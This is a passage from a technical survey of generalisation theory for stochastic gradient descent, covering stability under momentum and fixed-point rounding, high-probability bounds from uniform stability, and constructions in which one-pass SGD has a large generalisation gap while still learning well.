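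The sum contains the training loss, not its excess over the minimum. Lei and colleagues explain that smoothness alone could not justify using the excess, since that would lead to an excess risk of order 1/n and contradict the lower bound of Chen and colleagues. The bounds of Lei and colleagues still give the optimal order 1/√n, provided that SGD with momentum runs for at least about n/(1 − μ) steps and η/(1 − μ) is set roughly as one would set the step size of plain SGD.

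### Why the two results on momentum agree

One theorem makes Nesterov's method exponentially unstable, and the other makes SGD with Nesterov momentum stable. They differ in almost every condition:

| | Attia and Koren (2021) | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Full-batch | One random example per step |
| Momentum | Rises towards 1 | Constant, below 1 |
| Step size | Up to 1/β | At most of order (1 − μ)²/β |
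| Stability | Worst twin datasets | Average over random samples |
| Losses | One constructed Lipschitz loss | All smooth, convex, non-negative losses |

The step-size condition in the theorem for Nesterov momentum is enough on its own to exclude the three-step pattern above. At μ = 0.9, it allows steps of at most about 0.0018/β, roughly 550 times smaller than the step in that example. Under the classical schedule, where μ rises so that 1 − μ shrinks like 1/T, the condition would allow only steps of order 1/(βT²), which are too small to train with.

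Random sampling also matters, even under the worst-case definition. In the full-batch method, the recursion amplifies a difference of order 1/n throughout the run. With SGD, as in the burn-in argument, the runs separate with probability at most T/n. If they do, they are at most ηLT(T + 3) apart on an L-Lipschitz loss, even if μ reaches 1. The uniform stability of SGD with Nesterov momentum is therefore at most ηL²T²(T + 3)/n, which is polynomial in T. In the example with a hundred million examples and 250 steps, this bound is 0.16, while the uniform stability of the full-batch method is at least 1/3.

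Lei and colleagues prove a polynomial bound for rising momentum too, without assuming the Lipschitz condition. The bound rules out exponential growth, but for T ≥ n it no longer contains a factor that shrinks with n, so it does not show that more data would narrow the generalisation gap.

### Parameters on a grid

Rounding changes stability without changing the optimiser's formula. Computers can store parameters as fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of some spacing Δ. Shin and Park analysed gradient descent and SGD when each update, η times the gradient, is rounded to a multiple of Δ, starting with deterministic rounding to the nearest multiple.

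Suppose z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the loss is −zLw, training starts at w = 0, and ηL = Δ. Before rounding, the full-batch update is Δ times the fraction of ones in the sample. It rounds to Δ if more than half the examples are ones and to 0 otherwise. Consider two datasets that differ in one example, so that the first has n/2 ones and the second has n/2 + 1. After T steps, w is still 0 on the first dataset but has reached TΔ on the second. The uniform stability is therefore LΔT, however large n is.

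The gap is much smaller, because a random sample is rarely so close to a tie. It comes to about 0.2LΔT/√n here. In general, Shin and Park prove that the gap is at most 2ηL²T/√n for any L-Lipschitz loss when the examples take two values, and that it can reach order ΔLT/√n when ηL is clearly above Δ/2. Uniform stability cannot yield the 1/√n, since its worst case is the tie itself. With L = 1, η = Δ = 0.01, n = 10,000 and T = 1,000, the example gives:

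| Algorithm | Uniform stability | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, exact arithmetic | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| Gradient descent, rounding to nearest | 10 | 0.02 |
| Gradient descent, random rounding | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| SGD, rounding to nearest | 0.001 | 0.00025 |

Rounding to nearest multiplies the stability by 10,000 and the gap by 80. The expected population risk hardly changes, at −2.48 instead of −2.5.

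SGD does better here because it rounds the gradient of one training example at a time, and the two runs usually draw the same one. In one dimension, rounded steps on a shared smooth convex loss never push the runs apart as long as η < 2/β. Shin and Park bound the uniform stability by (2ηL + Δ)LT/n, and the instability in one example problem is of the same order.

This already fails in two dimensions. Shin and Park construct a smooth convex loss whose gradient at the origin is just small enough to round to zero. One grid step away, the gradient is slightly larger and rounds to Δ. A run on a dataset with only this loss never leaves the origin. A run on a neighbouring dataset leaves the origin when it draws the differing example, and then moves by Δ at nearly every step. For T up to n, the uniform stability is of order Δ²T²/n, compared with Δ²T/n in exact arithmetic. The construction uses L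 = Δ and η = 1, so the steps are no larger than the grid spacing, which is the regime where rounding matters most.

Random rounding goes up or down with probabilities that make the result correct on average. A change of order 1/n in the gradient then alters the rounded step only with a probability that shrinks with n, which removes the jump at a tie. However, the gap can grow with the number of parameters d, because many coordinates can round differently at once. Even after a single step, it can be of order √(η√d)/n for fixed L and Δ once η√d is large enough.

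These theorems assume exact gradients before rounding. Low-precision training often keeps a high-precision copy of the parameters and rounds only when it computes the loss, which Shin and Park's analysis does not cover.

### Comparing optimisers at equal progress

Comparing stability bounds after the same number of steps is unfair to an optimiser that makes more progress per step. Gradient descent reaches an optimisation error of order 1/T in T steps, with stability of order T/n. The stable accelerated method reaches the same error in about √T steps, up to logarithmic factors, and its stability is then of order (√T)²/n = T/n. With n = 10⁸, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the smallest sum of optimisation error and stability is 10⁻⁴ for both methods, which gradient descent reaches after 10,000 steps and the accelerated method after 100. Acceleration therefore saves computation but does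 not change the statistical guarantee. For heavy-ball momentum, the fair comparison is with plain SGD at step size η/(1 − μ).

Even at equal progress, a ranking by uniform stability can mislead when the worst twin datasets are untypical. In the table above, it puts rounded gradient descent last by a factor of 10,000, although that method's population risk is within 1% of the others'. The exponential lower bound for the original Nesterov method proves that uniform stability cannot give a useful guarantee for all smooth convex losses after more than about log n steps. However, the bound's twin datasets consist almost entirely of copies of one example, and its loss is bent exactly where the two runs pass, so it does not show that Nesterov's method has a larger generalisation gap than gradient descent on randomly drawn data.

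## From an expected gap to a guarantee with high probability

The stability bounds so far limit the expected gap, which is an average over all the training samples one might have drawn, but anyone who trains a model has only one sample. If the gap were 0.3 on half of all samples and −0.3 on the other half, the expected gap would be zero, but half of users would have a model that does much worse on new data than on the training data.

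Markov's inequality, the usual way to get from an average to a probability, implies that a non-negative quantity exceeds 100 times its mean at most 1% of the time. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) points out that the inequality does not apply to the generalisation gap, because the gap can be negative. For algorithms that minimise the empirical risk, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues bounded the average absolute value of the gap. Markov's inequality does apply to the absolute value, but the bound that holds with 99% probability is then 100 times the bound on the average.

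A high-probability bound gets looser when it must cover many runs of an algorithm. Someone who picks the best of 100 hyperparameter settings by training loss needs a bound that holds for all 100 at once, so the failure probability δ allowed for each must be 100 times smaller. With Markov's inequality, the bound grows 100-fold, whereas a bound proportional to log(1/δ) only doubles when δ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

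In this section, γ stands for uniform stability, not strong convexity, and δ for the failure probability, not a distance. All losses lie between 0 and M. Any guarantee must include a sampling error of order M/√n, even when γ = 0.

### From γ√n to γ

Bousquet and Elisseeff gave the first general bound in 2002. Replacing one training example changes the population risk by at most γ. It changes the empirical risk by at most γ + M/n, since the loss on each of the other examples moves by at most γ and the replaced one has weight 1/n. The gap therefore moves by at most 2γ + M/n. McDiarmid's inequality covers any function of n independent variables that moves by at most c when one of them changes: it exceeds its mean by c√(n log(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. The resulting bound on the gap is of order

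(γ√n + M/√n) · √log(1/δ).

For n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and M = 1, the term γ√n is 1, so the bound is vacuous, although the expected gap is at most 0.01. Such values of γ are typical. For example, on smooth convex losses with L = 1, the best stopping time, ηT = √n, gives a stability bound of 2/√n. The 2002 bound was therefore vacuous for the runs with the best guarantees on average, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues and Hardt and colleagues left a high-probability version as an open problem.

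Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, reduced γ√n to √(γM), which is 0.1 in the example. Their 2019 paper gives a short argument for a bound of the same order, which splits the sample into blocks of m examples. If the examples outside a block stay fixed, the algorithm is a γ-stable function of the block, so the old bound applies with m in place of n. The overall gap is the average of the block gaps, up to a term of order γ. For M = 1, the bound on each block gap is about γ√m + 1/√m, which is smallest at m = 1/γ. In the example, this means blocks of 100 examples and a bound of 0.2. The 2018 paper also proved that the mean square of the gap is of order γ² + M²/n, which suggested that the √n was an artefact of the proof.

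McDiarmid's inequality does not account for cancellation between examples, which *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) makes explicit. For each i, let gᵢ be the population risk minus the loss on zᵢ for a model trained with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example, averaged over the fresh example. By stability, the gap differs from the average of the gᵢ by at most 2γ. Since that model does not depend on zᵢ, gᵢ averages to zero over zᵢ, whatever the other examples are. Replacing another example zⱼ changes gᵢ by at most 2γ.

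These two properties make gᵢ and gⱼ almost uncorrelated. Any part of gᵢ that does not depend on zⱼ contributes nothing to the mean of the product gᵢgⱼ, because gⱼ averages to zero over zⱼ. The same holds the other way round. Only the parts that respond to each other's example remain, and each is at most 2γ, so the mean of gᵢgⱼ is at most 4γ². Adding up all the pairs gives

root mean square gap ≤ 2γ + √(4γ² + M²/n),

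which is 0.042 in the example. The 2002 argument would give the same stability term if all n of these variables were copies of a single one.

A bound on the mean square still gives a bound on the gap that grows like 1/√δ, which here is 0.42 with probability 99%. A logarithmic dependence on 1/δ requires higher moments. If (E|X|^p)^(1/p) is at most B, then |X| exceeds eB with probability at most e^(−p), so choosing p = log(1/δ) makes this probability at most δ. Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 bound has a stability term of order γ log n · log(n/δ), which they prove by recursion over smaller and smaller datasets. Bousquet and colleagues sharpened it to γ log n · log(1/δ) with a shorter proof. They group the examples into pairs, fours, eights and so on, and average out the dependence of gᵢ on one group at a time. Each of the log₂ n levels contributes a term of order pγ, so their sum has the factor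 log n.

### What became of the log n

That factor remained until August 2026, when Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that for every p ≥ 2

(E|gap|^p)^(1/p) ≤ 33pγ + M√(2p/n).

The gap is therefore of order γ log(1/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n) with probability 1 − δ.

Their proof first splits off the part of each gᵢ that depends on zᵢ alone. These parts are independent and produce the sampling term. The proof then handles all the remaining interactions in one step instead of level by level. For examples that are random signs, it reduces the problem to bounding the average of a product over all sign vectors. This average equals the expected number of fixed points of a random map, which sends each sign vector x to a random sign vector whose i-th entry has a mean aᵢ(x) that depends on the other signs. The expected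 number is bounded by a constant independent of n. To extend the result to any data distribution, the proof pairs every example with an independent copy and uses a random sign to choose between the two.

The table shows the stability terms for n = 10,000, γ = 0.01, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, without constants. The sampling term, about 0.02, is the same throughout.

| Bound | Stability term | Value |
|---|---|---|
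| Bousquet and Elisseeff | γ√(n log(1/δ)) | 2.1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák (2018) | √(γM log(1/δ)) | 0.21 |
| Feldman and Vondrák (2019) | γ log n · log(n/δ) | 1.3 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ log n · log(1/δ) | 0.42 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | γ log(1/δ) | 0.046 |

The 2018 bound is smaller here than the next two, which improve on it only when γ is smaller. Constants matter even more. With its factor of 33, the log-free bound comes to about 4 in this example, so it is vacuous, while the simple mean-square argument gives 0.42. When γ equals M/√n, the log-free bound is smaller than the mean-square bound only for failure probabilities below about 1 in 50,000. The log-free bound is mainly of theoretical interest, because it has the right form.

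### Learners that reach the bound

To show that the form is right, one needs a stable learner whose gap is that large. In 2020, Liu and Lu built one that has such a gap with constant probability. Each example is a vector along one of 4n² directions, pointing forwards or backwards, and the learner has to predict the vector itself. For each direction, it takes a majority vote among the training vectors and moves its prediction from zero by γ towards the winner. With so many directions, there is a good chance that no two training examples share one. The prediction for each training example then moves towards that example, and every training loss falls by γ. A new example is equally likely to point either way, so the population risk stays the same.

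For the sampling term, Liu and Lu make the vectors in half of the directions twice as long. A sample that happens to contain more short vectors than expected has a lower training loss. After rescaling, the gap is at least γ/4 + M/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64. They left the case of smaller probabilities open.

Bousquet and colleagues gave an example for small probabilities, but it is not a learning algorithm. They chose functions gᵢ of random signs whose sum contains γ(S² − n)/2, where S is the sum of the signs. Since S² reaches order n log(1/δ) with probability about δ, the average of the gᵢ reaches order γ log(1/δ). However, a single gᵢ can be as large as 50 in the running example, which is impossible for a loss between 0 and 1. Clipping the functions does not help because, as *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) explains, it takes effect just where γ log(1/δ)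 starts to exceed the sampling term.

Dewasurendra's paper, also from August 2026, gives a learner with bounded loss that avoids the problem. Every example has an enormous number of random ±1 features. The learner sums each feature's signs over the training sample and gives the feature zero weight unless the sum passes a threshold just below n/4. Above that threshold, the weight rises by γ for each additional positive example, up to a cap proportional to γ log(1/δ). The learner then lowers its loss on examples where the feature is positive and raises it where the feature is negative. On new data these changes cancel. In the training sample at least 62.5% of the signs are positive, so the training loss falls by an amount proportional to γ log(1/δ).

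A given feature reaches n/4 with probability below e^(−n/32), so the learner needs more than 10¹³⁰ features at n = 10,000 for one of them to get there often enough. Having this many features does not worsen stability, because replacing one example moves each weight by at most γ, and the learner combines the weighted features through maxima, which also move by only order γ. Groups of features with different caps cover different failure probabilities, so a single learner works for all δ down to e^(−cn), for a constant c.

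In November, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, found a learner that works for every sample size and every p ≥ 1. Its gap is at least

min{M, γp + M√(p/n)} / 256

with probability at least e^(−p). It also watches for features that are over-represented in the sample, here those positive in more than three quarters of the examples. The number of features is such that one of them crosses this threshold in a few per cent of samples. Each further positive example lowers the loss by another γ/2 wherever the feature is positive, and makes the event at most about eight times rarer. The reduction thus grows in proportion to γ while its probability falls exponentially, which is why log(1/δ) appears without a square root. No separate groups of features are necessary.

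The paper also gives a new proof of the log-free upper bound, which extends it to vectors such as gradients. For every n, M, γ and p ≥ 1, the largest p-th moment of the gap is therefore of order min{M, γp + M√(p/n)}. In the running example this is 0.02 at p = 1 and 0.13 at p = 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and it reaches the cap of 1 before p = 100. This settles the general conversion from uniform stability to the gap, except for constants. The constants are far apart, since the August theorem allows a stability term of about 90γp and the learner reaches γp/256.

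The November theorem also allows examples to have unequal influence. If replacing the example in position j changes the loss by at most γⱼ, the bound uses the root mean square of the γⱼ instead of their maximum. This helps with the fixed-order passes with shrinking steps analysed by Nikolakakis and colleagues, in which the first example always gets the largest step. With step size η₁/t at step t, one pass and n = 1000, the root mean square is about 25 times smaller than the maximum.

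### When the algorithm is random

Full-batch gradient descent is deterministic, so the conversion applies to it directly. For smooth convex losses with L = 1 and values between 0 and 1 on a unit ball, Feldman and Vondrák obtained an excess risk bound of order log(n/δ)/√n with probability 1 − δ. With the log-free conversion and about β√n steps of size 1/β, the same argument gives a bound of order log(1/δ)/√n.

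For SGD, uniform stability already averages over the algorithm's random draws, so the theorem applies to the loss averaged over all possible runs. The resulting bound holds with high probability over the sample, but it limits only the average gap across runs. Individual runs on the same sample can still have large positive and negative gaps that cancel in the average.

Feldman and Vondrák avoid this by fixing the sequence of draws first. SGD is then deterministic, and on smooth convex losses its stability is at most 2L²η times the number of draws of the most frequent example. K shuffled passes use every example exactly K times, so no example is drawn more often than average and the bound does not increase. With replacement, 10,000 draws from 10,000 examples typically pick some example six or seven times, which makes the bound six or seven times larger. After 100 passes, the most frequent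 example has come up about 140 times, so the bound is only 1.4 times larger. The resulting guarantee holds with high probability over both the sample and the draws.

This approach can fail completely on non-convex losses. In the earlier cosine example, with steps 2/t, n = 10,000 and T = 100,000, the averaged stability is at most 0.063. But for any fixed sequence of draws, replacing the first example drawn changes the final loss by at least 1/2. The averaged stability is small only because SGD rarely draws any particular example early, and this no longer helps once the draws are fixed.

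As a compromise, the November paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen defines γ as the root mean square, over the draws, of the difference in loss between two runs with the same draws. With high probability over the sample, the root mean square of the gap over the draws is then of order γ log(1/δ) plus the sampling term. Positive and negative gaps can no longer cancel, but an unlucky run can still have a much larger gap.

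How much this weakens the bound depends on the loss. In one pass with replacement, the number of times SGD draws a given example has mean 1 and root mean square 1.4, so for smooth convex losses the bound on γ grows by a factor of 1.4. On the cosine loss, the runs usually stay close but occasionally end far apart. If they separate with probability q, the average difference is of order q and the root mean square difference is of order √q, which is much larger when q is small.

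### Whether SGD behaves like the worst learner

The learners that reach the bound were designed for the proofs and are not SGD, but they show the limits of a general theorem. Dewasurendra points out that bounding an optimiser's uniform stability and then applying a theorem that uses only γ and M always leaves the term γ log(1/δ). A better guarantee for a particular optimiser must use more information, such as curvature, the data distribution or the algorithm's randomness.

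SGD itself can produce this tail if the parameters are unconstrained. One example is the earlier linear loss in one dimension, −zw with z = ±1 at random. After K full passes, the stability is γ = 2ηT/n and the gap is ηT z̄² = γ · nz̄²/2, where z̄ is the sample average of z. Since nz̄² behaves like the square of a standard normal variable, it exceeds x with probability roughly e^(−x/2), so the gap reaches γ log(1/δ) with probability roughly δ.

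As before, projection onto the interval from −1 to 1 caps the gap at |z̄|, which is of order √(log(1/δ)/n), the same as sampling error. With more dimensions, the long tail disappears even without projection. If the examples are uniformly random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, n‖z̄‖² typically stays within about 5% of its mean of 1, and the gap is close to γ/2 on almost every sample. The 2026 theorems leave open whether SGD's gap can reach γ log(1/δ) for a smooth convex loss on a bounded set when that value is much larger than the sampling error.

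## One-pass SGD: learning well without being stable

On convex losses with kinks, the η√T term makes the stability bound vacuous for a single pass with step size η of order 1/√n. One-pass SGD still learns these problems at the best possible rate. Either the gap between training and test loss is small and the stability bound overstates it, or the gap is large and SGD does well on new data anyway. Koren and colleagues proved that the second can happen.

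### The classical proof

The argument goes back to Nemirovsky and Yudin and compares SGD's path with the best model w*. Let D be the distance from the starting point w₁ to w*, and let gₜ be the gradient that SGD uses at step t, with length at most L. Projection onto a convex set that contains w* never increases the distance to w*, so expanding the square gives

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, wₜ − w*⟩ + η²L².

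Add this up over the n steps of the pass. All the distances cancel except the first and the last, which leaves

Σ ⟨gₜ, wₜ − w*⟩ ≤ D²/(2η) + ηL²n/2.

This inequality holds for any sequence of examples, even one that an adversary picks to make SGD do badly. Theorists call it a regret bound. It comes from online learning, where a learner must choose wₜ before seeing the example zₜ.

The next step uses the randomness of the data. The parameters wₜ depend only on z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, and zₜ is independent of those. Given wₜ, the gradient gₜ therefore equals the gradient of the population risk on average, and the convexity of R gives

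E⟨gₜ, wₜ − w*⟩ = E⟨∇R(wₜ), wₜ − w*⟩ ≥ E R(wₜ) − R(w*).

Finally, the risk of the average parameter vector w̄ is at most the average of the risks, again by convexity. Dividing by n yields

E R(w̄) − R(w*) ≤ D²/(2ηn) + ηL²/2,

and η = D/(L√n) makes the right side DL/√n. With D = L = 1 and n = 10,000, the step size is 0.01 and the bound on the excess risk is 0.01.

This way of turning a regret bound into a guarantee about new data is called online-to-batch conversion, and Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) contains a general version. The conversion also gives a high-probability bound when the losses lie between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − δ, the average risk along the path exceeds R(w*) by at most the regret bound divided by n, plus 2√(2 log(2/δ)/n). In the example, with δ = 0.01, the excess is at most 0.01 + 0.065 = 0.075. The bound has no stability parameter, so a kink in the loss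 does not weaken it.

The analysis doesn't involve the empirical risk or the generalisation gap either. As Chewi (2026) writes in *Lectures on Optimization*, SGD minimises the population risk directly. This also takes less computation, since full-batch gradient descent needs about n times as many gradients to bring the empirical risk within order 1/√n of its minimum.

The proof does supply an estimate of the test loss. Since wₜ does not depend on zₜ, the loss f(wₜ; zₜ) just before step t is an unbiased estimate of the test loss R(wₜ). Averaging these losses over the pass estimates the average test loss of the models along the path. The loss on the same examples after the pass has no such guarantee, as the next example shows.

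### A problem where the training loss ends up high

In the problem of Koren and colleagues, each example z is a list of d random bits. Each bit is 1 with probability only 1/(4n²). The model has two numbers for each position i in the list, a weight aᵢ and a flag bᵢ, and all of them start at zero. The loss is the sum of three terms:

- √(Σ zᵢaᵢ²), the length of the weight vector after deleting the positions where z has a 0;
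- maxᵢ (aᵢ + bᵢ);
- −(1/d) Σ zᵢbᵢ.

The third term raises the flag bᵢ slightly whenever SGD uses an example with a 1 at position i. Before step t, the highest flags therefore belong to the positions that have had a 1 in every example so far. The second term makes SGD pick one of these positions and lower both its weight and its flag by η. That is far more than the flag had risen, so SGD never picks the position again. When several positions tie, Koren and colleagues assume that SGD picks the first one in the list.

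Any given position is extremely unlikely to have a 1 in every example so far, but d is so large that such a position probably exists at every step. SGD chooses it using only those examples, so later examples, whose bits are almost all 0, very likely have a 0 there. The first term then has no slope at that position, and no later step moves the weight back towards zero. With probability at least 1/2, this pattern holds through the entire pass.

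The table shows the result for n = 4, where i₁ to i₄ are the positions that SGD stepped into. It leaves out the second and third terms of the loss, which are negligible.

| Example | Bit at i₁ | Bit at i₂ | Bit at i₃ | Bit at i₄ | Loss when SGD used it | Loss after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | η√3 |
| z₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | η√2 |
| z₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | η |
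| z₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A new example, almost always | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Every example had zero loss when SGD used it, but later steps raised its loss. For large n, the training loss after the pass is about (2/3)η√n. With η = 1/(2√n), this is about 1/3 at every sample size, or about 0.12 if SGD returns the average of its parameter vectors. The model w = 0 has zero training loss.

The same model is almost perfect on new data. A new example has a 1 at any of the n chosen positions with probability at most 1/(4n), and Koren and colleagues bound the population risk by η/√n. For n = 10,000 and η = 0.005, this bound is 0.00005.

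Their theorem shows that, for every step size η, the empirical risk exceeds its minimum by at least order min{η√n, 1/(η√n)}, and the generalisation gap is at least of the same order. For η up to about 1/√n, the loss and the distribution depend on n but not on η, so the effect occurs on the same problem at every such step size, though the training loss shrinks in proportion to η. Above 1/√n, the effect weakens as η grows, because SGD hits the boundary of the unit ball and the projection undoes part of the effect.

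### Training loss above test loss

In this problem the gap is about −1/3, so the model's loss is much lower on new data than on the training data.

The expected gap equals on-average stability, so its negative sign means that training on an example increases the model's loss on that example. If z₁ is in the sample, SGD's later steps move only into positions where z₁ has a 1. With a different first example, those steps would go elsewhere, and the model's loss on z₁ would be almost zero.

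A large gap of the opposite sign is impossible for one-pass SGD when every individual loss is convex and η is of order 1/√n. To see this, split the expected gap into two parts:

E[R(w̄) − R_S(w̄)] = E[R(w̄) − R(w*)] + E[R_S(w*) − R_S(w̄)].

The first part is the excess risk, which the classical proof bounds. The second is at most the gap between the empirical risk of w* and the minimum empirical risk. Koren and colleagues show that this gap is at most 4LD/√n on average, where D is now the diameter of the allowed set. Their proof uses the stability of a different algorithm, which minimises the empirical risk plus a small quadratic penalty. Because this algorithm is stable, the population and empirical risks of its output are close. The population risk is at least R(w*) and the empirical risk is close to the minimum, so the minimum cannot be far below R(w*).

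Convexity of each individual loss is essential here. The classical proof requires only that the population risk be convex, and Koren and colleagues use this to build a problem with non-convex individual losses. These losses contain quadratic terms with random signs, and SGD moves into positions where the sample happens to contain too many minus signs. The training loss then falls below the population risk by at least order η²n, which is a constant at η = 1/√n. The excess risk is still of order 1/√n, so even a large gap in the direction that normally signals overfitting need not be harmful.

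### "Not algorithmically stable in any sense"

Koren and colleagues conclude from the first example that SGD "is not algorithmically stable in any sense". If the generalisation gap is constant, the on-average stability parameter is constant too, and the parameter for every stronger kind of stability is at least as large.

The phrase needs two qualifications. First, it applies only to worst-case problems with non-smooth losses, since Hardt and colleagues' bound shows that one-pass SGD is stable at the same step size on smooth convex losses. Second, it concerns the absolute size of the gap between training and test loss. The split above shows that the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most order 1/√n in expectation, which limits overfitting. But this one-sided bound is a poor way to predict the test loss from the training loss, because here it would only show that the test loss is at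 most about 1/3, when it is almost zero.

The example also rules out other explanations of why SGD generalises. One is uniform convergence, meaning that the empirical risk is close to the population risk for every model in some set. This fails here for any set that contains SGD's output, even one chosen after seeing the data. Another is that SGD behaves like a minimiser of the empirical risk with some hidden penalty, but here SGD does not come close to minimising the empirical risk.

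Adding a penalty that makes the same loss γ-strongly convex does not fix the problem. With γ at least 1/√n and the standard step size 1/(γt), the gap is still of order 1/(γ√n), while the excess risk for strongly convex losses is of order 1/(γn), up to a logarithmic factor. For γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor, the gap is 0.1 and the excess risk is 0.001. The gap falls to order 1/√n only if γ is a constant, and a penalty that strong would ruin the model's performance on the original loss.

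### How many dimensions the example requires

The first construction needs an extremely large number of dimensions, because the probability that a given position has a 1 in each of n − 1 examples is only (4n²)^(−(n−1)).

Schliserman, Sherman and Koren sharply reduced the required dimension in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024). They replaced the separate coordinates with directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, an idea from a 2016 construction by Vitaly Feldman. A space of dimension proportional to n has room for exponentially many such directions. Each example is a random subset of these directions, and the loss penalises a model that points along a direction in the subset.

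Steps along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another, and the interference adds up over many steps. Schliserman and colleagues avoid this by using many separate copies of the space and having SGD take one step in each. They also need a record of the examples SGD has seen, which they store in additional coordinates. Each example comes with a random number between 1 and n² that determines where its record goes, so it is reasonably likely that no two records collide. The total dimension is of order n², up to logarithmic factors.

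Their loss is also differentiable, so there is only one gradient at each point. With a kinked loss, one can object that the result depends on which slope the proof lets SGD use at a kink, as in the tie-breaking rule above. The differentiable loss must still bend very sharply. If it were β-smooth with β at most 2/η, Hardt and colleagues' bound would limit the gap after one pass to 2L²η. For η = 0.01 and L = 1, that limit is 0.02, so a larger gap requires β above 200.

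Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni reduced the dimension to order n log n in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. In their construction, SGD stays at the origin for the first n/16 steps and only stores the examples. With good probability, some direction belongs to all of these examples and to none of the remaining ones, and SGD moves along it for the rest of the pass. The model then has a large loss on these n/16 examples, which makes the average training loss constant at η = 1/√n. New examples rarely contain the direction.

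Apart from the logarithm, this is the smallest possible dimension. When d is much smaller than n, standard covering arguments show that the empirical risk is within about √(d/n) of the population risk for every model in the ball, so no algorithm can have a constant generalisation gap. But the constants in the theorem are large, and for 10,000 examples it requires about 130 million parameters.

### Drawing the examples with replacement

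Sampling with replacement removes the underfitting. Once the sample S is fixed, SGD draws each example from it independently of the current parameters. The classical proof then applies with R_S in place of R, and it shows that after n steps the empirical risk is within order 1/√n of its minimum. *Online Learning* notes that a pass without replacement minimises the population risk but can fail to minimise the empirical risk.

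Koren and colleagues show that with-replacement SGD does not overfit within n steps, even though it optimises the training loss and is unstable on non-smooth losses. With η = D/(L√n), where D is the diameter, and an average that gives earlier parameter vectors more weight, the expected excess risk is at most 10LD/√n.

The proof splits each draw into two cases. At step t, SGD has drawn at most t − 1 different examples, so the next one is new with probability at least 1 − (t − 1)/n, and the classical argument then applies. Otherwise the draw repeats an old example. Repeats could do harm only if the current model did much better than w* on the old examples while doing worse on new data. But the best model for k random examples beats w* on them by at most 4LD/√k per example on average, by the same result that limited the gap above. The repeats therefore add only an error of order 1/√n. The average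 gives the later vectors less weight because new examples become rarer towards the end of the run.

The generalisation gap is small because both the excess risk and the optimisation error are small. But the parameters are still just as unstable. Koren and colleagues construct a problem with random fair bits in which SGD steps into positions that have had a 0 in every example drawn so far. If one training example is replaced, then after SGD draws the replaced example, about half of the positions that the first run chooses are no longer available to the second. The two runs end up a distance of order η√n apart, even on average over random samples. At the usual step size this distance does not shrink with n, while the generalisation gap on every problem is at most of order 1/√n.

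| SGD for n steps, η of order 1/√n, worst case | Without replacement | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between runs, averaged over samples | Constant | Constant |
| Excess of the empirical risk over its minimum | Constant | Order 1/√n |
| Size of the expected gap | Constant | Order 1/√n |
| Excess risk | Order 1/√n | Order 1/√n |

Argument stability is the same in both columns but the generalisation gap differs, so argument stability alone does not determine the size of the gap. The excess risk has the same rate in both columns despite the different gaps, so the gap does not determine how well the model does on new data. Koren and colleagues describe with-replacement SGD as stable only in the most general sense of stability, which is equivalent to the generalisation gap.

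### Accurate about the gap, useless for new data

For one-pass SGD without replacement on non-smooth losses, the stability bound and the gap in the example are both of order η√n, so the bound is as tight, up to a constant, as a worst-case bound on the gap can be. The analysis becomes loose only when one adds the size of the gap to the training loss to bound the test loss. In the example with η = 1/(2√n), both are 1/3, so their sum is 2/3. The true test loss is almost zero because the gap is negative and cancels the training loss.

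Choosing the step size by the stability bound would make matters worse. The following table uses n = 10,000 and D = L = 1, and omits constants in the last column.

| Step size η | Classical bound on excess risk | Worst-case gap, η√n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Shrinking the step size reduces the gap a hundredfold, but the guarantee for new data becomes fifty times weaker.

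Stability is still useful for bounding the training loss. In a shuffled pass, SGD draws each example from those it has not yet used, so the example's expected loss may differ from the average over the whole sample, but by at most the order of the stability parameter. Koren and colleagues use this to show that K freshly shuffled passes with η = D/(Ln^(3/4)√K) bring the expected empirical risk within 3LD/(n^(1/4)√K) of its minimum. For a single pass, no step size gives a better worst-case rate than n^(−1/4). With n = 10,000, that rate is 0.1, while with-replacement SGD reaches order 0.01 in the same number of steps.

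A low training loss is not a better guide to excess risk than stability. Burla and Livni construct a convex problem in 6n dimensions on which, with probability at least 1/2, every model whose empirical risk is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has constant excess risk. One-pass SGD still has excess risk of order 1/√n on that problem, because the classical proof covers all convex problems of this kind.

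### Where the example applies

The large gap requires a loss with kinks or very sharp bends, roughly as many parameters as examples or more, and a specially constructed distribution. Many common models lack at least one of these. Linear predictors with bounded weights and inputs and a Lipschitz loss, such as support vector machines with the hinge loss, satisfy uniform convergence in any dimension, so their gap is at most of order 1/√n whichever algorithm trains them. The hinge loss has a kink, so the general stability bound is still vacuous for one pass at η = 1/√n, but here it overstates the gap as well.

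The classical guarantee is much broader, covering every convex Lipschitz problem in any dimension, but only for a single pass. From the first step of a second pass, the parameters already depend on the next example, so the proof no longer applies. Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove that with the same step size, η of order 1/√n, one more pass can raise the excess risk to a constant.

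## Repeated passes and full-batch gradient descent: instability that does cause overfitting

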